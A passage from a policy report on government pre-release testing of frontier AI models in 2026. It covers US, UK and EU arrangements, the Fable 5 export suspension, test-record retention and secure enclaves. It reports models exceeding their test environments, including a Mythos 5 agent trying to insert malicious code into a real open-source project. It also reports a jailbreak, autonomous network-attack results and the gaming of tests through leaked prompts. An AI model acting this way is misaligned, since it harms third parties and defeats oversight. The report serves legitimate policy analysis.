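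The practical objection is that keeping the framework unpublished may limit who takes part. Companies outside the briefings have to decide whether to submit their most valuable product without knowing the terms, and some in the industry told Semafor that these companies may stay out. Stan reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Review before release matters especially for these developers because they publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot recall a model afterwards. Allies also lacked details, and Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, which affects bodies such as UK AISI.

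There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA. Neither reason applies to the rules for handling a company's secrets or to how officials choose partners, so the White House could publish those parts and keep the rest classified. It has not given a security reason for withholding them, and declined to comment when Axios asked.

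CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public. No report of its release seems to have appeared by early December, so it is probably still unpublished.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of government power over a release in 2026 occurred outside the framework, before the agencies had finished writing it. In early June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with guardrails that diverted questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model.

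On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the letter reportedly came after Amazon shared a report with the administration describing a jailbreak of Mythos 5. The report made officials worry about Chinese access. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintained the government had misunderstood the problem.

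Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it did so to ensure compliance. A provider cannot exclude foreigners without collecting proof of nationality from every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls of this kind. A lasting restriction could therefore have led providers to hold more personal data about their users, in addition to any prompts they retain.

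The government eased some limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. News Anyway reports that Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted set of American organisations.

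Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is awkward because the administration had just disclaimed any preclearance requirement. The two positions are legally compatible, because the June order limits only what section 3 authorises and the letter relied on export controls. Ghaffary and Eastland note that lawyers questioned whether export controls can govern access to a model at all. Either way, a company is under pressure to accept a request from a government that has just taken its product off sale, even when it is free to refuse.

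### Other releases after the order

OpenAI had seen an example of that by the time it prepared GPT-5.6. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the US government had asked the company to begin with a preview of a version called GPT-5.6 Sol. The preview would go only to partners the administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland write that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, and Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI beforehand.

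This resembles the joint selection of partners in section 3, though the emphasis differs. In the order, developers "collaborate" with the government on the choice, while in Altman's account the administration approved the names. The government's role in GPT-5.6 is well supported, since the developer's own chief executive described it. It is not clear from these accounts what officials tested, if anything, or whether they had the model for close to 30 days.

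Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. That is evidence of early access, but not of a designation or any change to the model.

All of these releases came before the framework was completed on 1 August, so none can show how it works. They may still be a fair guide to it, because Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

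The evidence is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. OpenAI first offered it to a limited set of organisations. This would fit the framework but does not establish that the government was involved, since companies also stage releases on their own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before the order.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. The accord is separate from Executive Order 14409 and does not implement section 3 of the order or give the government access to any model.

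Its signatories promise four layers of checks at each company. During training and after deployment, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator provides an independent assessment of it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" to incidents Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached beyond their test environments.

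| | Framework under the June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model or the controls | Government agencies | Company staff and an external auditor |
| When | Before trusted partners get the model | During training and deployment |
| Risks named | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that gain unintended access to systems |
| Text | Unpublished | Posted online by the president |
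| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the White House "went in the other direction" from the June order. The emphasis did move from government scrutiny to what Trump called self-policing, but the accord does not repeal the order, and a developer could take part in both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it lacks provisions that would have made it legally binding or easier to enforce. It contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, names no auditors and sets no technical standard for them to apply. Legal pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as the Federal Trade Commission. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the commission's investigation of several AI companies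 to compel testimony and documents.

Sanger (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that officials had recognised even then that pledges alone would not be enough. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, thought the accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Sacks may be right about an international agreement, but Congress could also legislate without waiting for one. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

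Sanger also writes that the accord goes further than the Biden pledges because companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The accord's wording, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is weaker. It calls for an external auditor or evaluator to carry out "independent assessments", which they could do on occasional visits.

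The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
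- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without knowing which standards to check against. The commitment on the board committee is weaker than the rest because companies only have to aim for the date. The auditors report their findings to the committee, and the quoted wording includes no duty to share them with the government or the public.

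## Testing outside the US: the UK AI Security Institute and the European Commission

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests many of the same models as CAISI but has no legal right to access them. It is part of a government department, and Parliament has given it no powers of its own, so every test depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked two American developers to delay the institute's access to their new models until US officials had tested them. The European Commission has a stronger legal position because the EU's AI Act lets it demand access to a model and, since 2 August 2026, fine a company that refuses.

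### How UK AISI gets its models

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was a political statement with no legal force. It set no deadline for handing over a model and did not specify which version the tester would get.

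Disagreements soon arose over what this meant in practice. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if they found a risk. Politico reported in April that several developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had still not let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its US counterpart jointly tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

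In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, a medical regulator might examine a diagnostic product built on a model, but it would have little reason to see the model itself before release.

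The UK government has published its 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. They are not legally binding, and they deal as much with AI in public services and the economy as with security. They do not specify how many days of access the institute gets before a release, whether it gets a version with reduced safeguards, or who keeps the test record. Microsoft has also signed an agreement with the institute, similar to the one it made with CAISI in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

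Anthropic has been more specific about what it provides. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, summarises the company's September 2025 account. Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. It said the researchers had worked with early safeguards and classifier data while trying to get around the protections, and that it had changed its defences in response to their findings.

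That is much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. But the description comes from the company, which chose what to give and did not commit to a minimum for its next model. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after UK AISI had had access to it for less than a week. Without published terms, an outsider can't tell whether a developer that withholds a model has broken a promise.

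### The April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's best-known test of 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in Washington. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which used capture-the-flag challenges like those in the o1 evaluation. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

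A single challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many steps across several machines. The institute therefore also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

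Testers told the model to attack and gave it network access. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

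Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model. The table combines the first results with those in the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, which also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
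| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. By the usual statistical method, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from 3 to 6 is also weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap that large in favour of the newer one nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had got stuck, makes a real improvement more likely.

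The ranges were easier targets than most large companies would be, because they had no human defenders or defensive software and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. But performance was still improving as the model approached its token budget, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might do better.

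The institute probably tested Mythos Preview before its limited release. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February and announced the model on 7 April, when it gave a small number of partners access. The institute published its results after the announcement, but it later called the work "pre-deployment testing". In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to "both Mythos and Fable before they were released", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither statement gives a date, and because Mythos Preview never went on general sale, "pre-deployment" could also mean that the institute got it at about the same time as the partners.

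The institute does not say in its account how long it had access to the model or whether Anthropic had reduced the safeguards. But the model carried out simulated attacks when told to, so refusals cannot have hindered the tests much.

Ministers quickly cited the test in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, as evidence that AI's cyber abilities were growing faster than expected. The letter added that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. In February, the institute had published a narrower estimate, that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Readers of the letter could easily have mistaken a finding about hacking tasks for one about AI in general.

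### When a test got out of hand

Deep access also carries risks for the developer. In the summer the institute tested Anthropic's next model of this kind, Mythos 5, with a live internet connection and the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 cyber test runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

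Ticong reports that Anthropic blamed failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. The institute had deliberately created conditions that no ordinary customer would have, so the episode is poor evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in normal use. But it showed that testing a model without its safeguards can put people outside the test at risk.

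Anthropic later ran its own simulations on the successor, Mythos 5.1. It found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI had found the original problem, so it was an obvious body to check the improvement before release, but it was not given the opportunity.

### The request to let the US test first

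Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times broke the story, and according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office played this down, pointing out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before.

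Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, explained the gap when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who heads the Commons committee on business and trade. According to the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". But Ticong points out that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review. The restriction alone therefore doesn't explain the change.

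A possible explanation came later in September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

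The senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners got them. The official's reason, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that "they're American companies". The official also said Washington had applied the same policy to each new frontier model. If so, the institute's earlier tests must have taken place after American ones. That is possible, but Business Standard describes the request as a change of policy, and the first visible effect was in September.

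Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, though it had said when announcing Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The British government said the institute was still working closely with both companies and with Washington.

Politico's report does not establish that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Mint's summary says Anthropic "appears" to have complied, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* describes the request as the reason. Compliance is the most likely explanation, but no public account gives the date of the request, and Anthropic has not confirmed the link. The trouble during the summer's tests might also have made the company more cautious.

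On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the institute early access. LBC, also relying on the Telegraph, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, for the change. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

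There is therefore weaker evidence for the reversal than for the original request. The reversal does fit with the institute reporting new results for OpenAI models by 1 December. It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

### What consent is worth

The request affected the order of testing, and nothing in Politico's account suggests a permanent ban. There is a reasonable security case for the request. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the country where it was built will want to repair its own systems before more people have the model. But the UK is a close ally and uses much of the same software, so it also needs to find those flaws early.

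Delay can also remove much of the value of a test. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 May and gives it to US officials on 1 April. If they take 30 days, the maximum under Executive Order 14409, the institute's turn comes on release day. The institute could still measure what the model can do, but the developer could no longer fix a weakness in the safeguards before customers had the model. To give the institute even two weeks, the developer would have to finish the model earlier or postpone the launch, and it is not obliged to do either.

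As far as outsiders can tell, developers still trusted UK AISI. De Zoete wrote of "long-standing arrangements" with them. But a developer that consents to British testing also has to deal with its own government, which can restrict exports and award contracts. Enikos.gr describes the companies as choosing between withholding models from the institute and displeasing the White House. Three months earlier, the Commerce Department had caused Anthropic to take two models offline, so the White House had little need of a formal order to persuade developers.

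Britain had no legal claim to counter this, so it had to rely on lobbying. The lobbying seems to have worked within about three weeks of Politico's report, faster than most legal proceedings, partly because the institute has skills that developers and American officials value. A government without a comparable institute would have had less to bargain with. Even Britain may have missed the period when testing Mythos 5.1 would have been most useful.

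### The European Commission's power to demand access

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the provider's consent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, carries out the evaluation after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.

The Commission can evaluate a model in two situations. The first is when it suspects a breach of the Act and the documents it has obtained from the provider are not enough to settle the matter. The second is when it is investigating systemic risk (risk that could affect the EU as a whole) from one of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The most obvious reason to open such an investigation is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts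 that advises the AI Office, but the Commission can start one without an alert.

The AI Office may begin with a structured conversation with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. If it then wants access to the model, it sends a request stating the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, and can also ask for source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

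Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose similar fines on a provider that withholds documents or supplies misleading ones.

Article 93 gives the Commission a further power that neither UK AISI nor CAISI has. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also fine a provider under Article 101 for ignoring such a demand.

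The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the Commission had used Article 92 by early December 2026. The Act does not require it to announce an evaluation, and a case would probably begin with a private request for documents. A lack of public cases in the first four months would therefore be weak evidence that the Commission had not used the article.

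Article 92 lets the Commission compel access to a model, but only if it has grounds for an evaluation and follows a procedure. The Commission does not get a fixed period with every new model before release, and a model may have been on sale for months before it can be evaluated. UK AISI's access is easier to lose, but it has often come while developers could still change their safeguards with little effort.

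The Commission might also have struggled to get access to Mythos 5.1 itself. The Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A British law on the same lines would have had the same gap. The Commission might get round it through Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale and uses the same underlying model with more restrictions. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could demand access to it and ask Anthropic to lift the restrictions for the test. The EU's courts would have to decide whether Article 92 allows this.

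A European demand would not remove American pressure either. The Commission could fine a company for refusing access, and the company could get into trouble with the US government for granting it, especially if the US imposed export controls again. But the Commission would at least have two advantages that UK AISI lacked in September. It would make its request under a law, with a deadline, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing.

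## Who keeps the records of a government test

When a government tests a frontier model on the developer's servers, both can end up with a copy of the prompts and outputs. Each has reasons to limit what the other keeps, but neither can easily check what the other has kept.

### Why testers want the provider to keep nothing

Many of the questions government testers ask are secret. A prompt about one step in making a pathogen, for example, reveals that officials think the step is difficult and worth worrying about.

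A leaked question is no longer a fair test either, because a later model may be trained on it and reproduce the answer without having the skill. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning, uses a hidden set of tasks for this reason. A leak can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer could train the model to refuse the exact prompts in a test of harmful requests, but it might still answer the same requests worded differently.

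Leaks of this kind seem to be common, and they don't require anyone to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. It also cites newer work showing that leaks inflate scores more when more of the test has leaked and when the model is larger.

With an ordinary API, the provider receives the tester's prompts as readable text. Trask, Messing and colleagues think those prompts could end up in later training even with a contract and a system that logs nothing. For example, an engineer might copy a batch of failed requests to investigate a bug, and a colleague might later add it to a training set.

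### What the provider loses without logs

The provider's best reason for keeping logs is security. A tester may have a version of the model without safeguards, and anyone who stole the tester's password would have it too. Honest tests can also go wrong. In UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. Investigators need a transcript to reconstruct what happened. If only the tester has one, the provider has to rely on the tester to notice the problem and report it.

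Logs also help explain odd results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The system recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the response. A tester who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

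The two sides may also disagree about a score. The full report on o1 and its summary give different figures for the same hacking tasks, and the original transcripts would show which figures are correct.

One possible compromise is a log that leaves out the prompts. Charnock and colleagues propose audit trails that record who connected to a server, which files they opened and what operations they ran. Such a trail could reveal a stolen account through a login from an unexpected place or a sudden rise in use, though it would not show what the thief asked. The tester could keep the full transcripts and hand over the relevant ones in a dispute, but the developer would have to trust the tester's selection.

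### What is public about logging

NIST has not published the text of CAISI's agreements, and the British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not specify who keeps the test records. It is therefore unclear whether CAISI or its British counterpart can forbid a developer to log government test prompts, or when either side must delete its records. Private contracts may cover both points.

Google has been a little more open. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that "zero-logging protocols and rigorous contractual safeguards" have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. It lists national AI safety and security institutes among Google's outside testers, but does not specify which testers get these terms or whether there are exceptions, such as for a security investigation.

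Anthropic's published policy requires at least 30 days' retention for Covered Models on every platform that offers them, and the company names no exception for evaluators. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize, an independent tester, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

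In July, ARC Prize did test Claude Opus 5 on tasks it does not fully publish (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Opus 5 is not on the list of Covered Models, so the obstacle was probably the retention rule rather than a wider dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic's published 30-day rule may not cover a government's tests of a model before release. Anthropic designated Mythos 5.1 a Covered Model on 31 August, the day before launch, so the policy would not have applied to any test earlier that month. Private terms would have governed such a test, and they could have been stricter or looser.

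### The EU code's rule on test runs

The European Union has a public rule on this in the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025). Signatories promise not to undermine outside evaluations "by storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators expressly permit it.

Under ordinary API terms, the provider keeps logs unless it grants the customer an exception, but under the code the evaluator decides whether logs are kept. The ban on analysis is useful because a provider could otherwise learn from the prompts as they arrived, without storing anything. Read literally, the ban would also require the provider to get the evaluator's permission to run the safety classifiers that check each request in real time. An evaluator testing the finished product would presumably give permission, since the classifiers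 are part of what it wants to test.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the voluntary code as not legally binding but the default way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory that secretly logged a test would therefore break its commitment without breaking a statute, though it would find it harder to cite the code as proof of compliance. A developer that has not signed has made no such commitment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might still influence what people expect of frontier developers outside Europe.

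The rule protects "independent external" evaluators, meaning people or organisations that do not depend on the developer and reach their conclusions free of its control. UK AISI and CAISI could probably qualify. But the rule is one of the duties for evaluations that signatories arrange as part of their risk assessment under the code, so it is debatable whether it also covers a test under a separate agreement with the UK or US government.

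A developer does not have to use outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searches for evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified.

The code is less strict about evaluators' own records. Evaluators must have security protocols and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see, but the appendix on outside evaluations sets no deadline for them to delete the developer's information.

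### What a government might keep

A government's file on a model can include details of its safeguards as well as test scores. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of how their safeguards fit together, known weaknesses, content policies and classifier scores. Combined with a tester's record of successful attacks, such a file would be a good guide to getting past the safeguards.

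These files are meant for readers beyond the testing team. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Two governments may be involved in the same work. According to NIST (2025), CAISI and UK AISI jointly conducted the security research that led to improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. A developer that negotiates deletion with one government may therefore still have to ask what the other kept.

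Some secondary uses of test records would benefit the public. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, testers could report it to the Treasury-led clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 creates to confirm such flaws and coordinate patches. Few people would object to that. Using test records for hacking abroad or to justify export controls would be more controversial, and it is not publicly known whether the rules under the order's nondisclosure clause prevent such uses.

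In Europe, the regulator may also receive test material. The code of practice suggests securely releasing test data and code to the AI Office as one way to show that a result is reproducible. This would help the office check a company's claims, but it would also give the material to a body that can investigate the company.

A tester that deletes everything after each test loses the old questions and scores it needs to compare one generation of models with the next, as UK AISI did when it estimated how fast hacking ability was growing. It has less need to keep the exact wording of an attack that worked, especially once the developer has fixed the weakness. An agreement could set a long retention period for scores and a short one for working attacks, and require a log of every agency that opens the records.

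### Deeper access and its security costs

The sensitivity of the government's records depends on how much the developer lets the tester see. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | What the tester gets | Main security costs |
|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Black-box access, including versions with fewer safeguards; the model's written reasoning; the topics in its training data; basic facts about its safeguards | A tester could misuse a version that does not refuse |
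| Access Level 2 | Probabilities for each piece of output; further training on the tester's own data; the responses of the safety classifiers | A tester could work out the model's size and design; records of successful attacks could leak |
| Access Level 3 | The model's full internals; detailed training data; the thresholds at which filters act; full internal test reports | A tester could reconstruct parts of the model; rivals could copy its training methods |

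They suggest the first level for minor updates and models that pose little risk, the second for large jumps in ability, and the third for a step change or when the release decision depends on the test result. The tester gets at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third. The levels are a guide, and a developer could give deep access to the model but little information about how it was made, or the reverse.

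More time cannot fully replace deeper access. For example, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data. Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could already offer the second level of access. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

CAISI and UK AISI both test models from rival developers, so their testers can also carry know-how from one company to another without meaning to. To limit leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving each tester only the information the job requires and dividing duties between staff. They also suggest nondisclosure agreements, and supervised reading rooms for the most sensitive documents.

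Such measures, already used in other industries, take staff time, and a developer preparing a launch may have little to spare. A single liaison at the company could reduce the burden. Most of these safeguards protect the developer from the tester but do little to stop the developer from seeing the tester's questions.

### How a secure enclave hides both sides' secrets

In an ordinary test, one side has to take a risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that either the developer sends its model to the tester or the tester sends its questions to the developer. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, wants the two sides to put the model and the questions into a secure enclave instead. An enclave is a protected environment on a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read.

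The protection starts in the chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to create a private signing key. When an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who removed the memory while the machine was running would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops.

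Encryption is no help if the software inside the enclave sends the secrets out. The chip therefore calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expected. This check is called attestation. A test then runs as follows:

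1. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint before sending anything.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
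4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads its questions and its own code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed. It then shuts down.

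Anthropic and UK AISI staff tried an early version with OpenMined in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, confirms that the pilot used none of Anthropic's own models. The team used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released in 2019, as a stand-in, and the test data was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology material. The model and the data were already public, so the pilot had no real secrets to protect, and the researchers could see the model's full design.

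The pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. Most of the work was writing, reviewing and approving the code.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In August 2026 Google announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of dangerous and harmful requests. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and judged the results themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, so a government body has used the method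 on a commercial model.

The paper by Trask, Messing and colleagues explains the method but gives no scores for the model. They call the test the first of its kind, but many of them work for Google or OpenMined and have a stake in it.

It fell short of a government test of a new frontier model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model on sale since 2025, ran on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would need about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such chips. Trask, Messing and colleagues expect the largest models to need whole clusters of protected machines. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about the model.

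*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published before the Google test, called for large efficiency gains before anyone relied on such methods for frontier models. The Google test partly addressed that concern, but only for a small model. Encryption itself slows the chips by less than 5%, so the harder problems are coordinating many machines and getting lawyers and engineers to agree.

The guarantee was also weaker than the general design allows. In theory, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read what is inside the enclave. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and supplied the services that signed and verified the attestation report. The testers therefore had to place considerable trust in the company they were testing. Google also couldn't run Gemini on open-source components alone, so the testers could not inspect some of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted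 it.

A government with highly secret test questions could reduce its reliance on the developer by using another company's cloud, but it would still have to trust the chip manufacturer. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier kinds of secure hardware.

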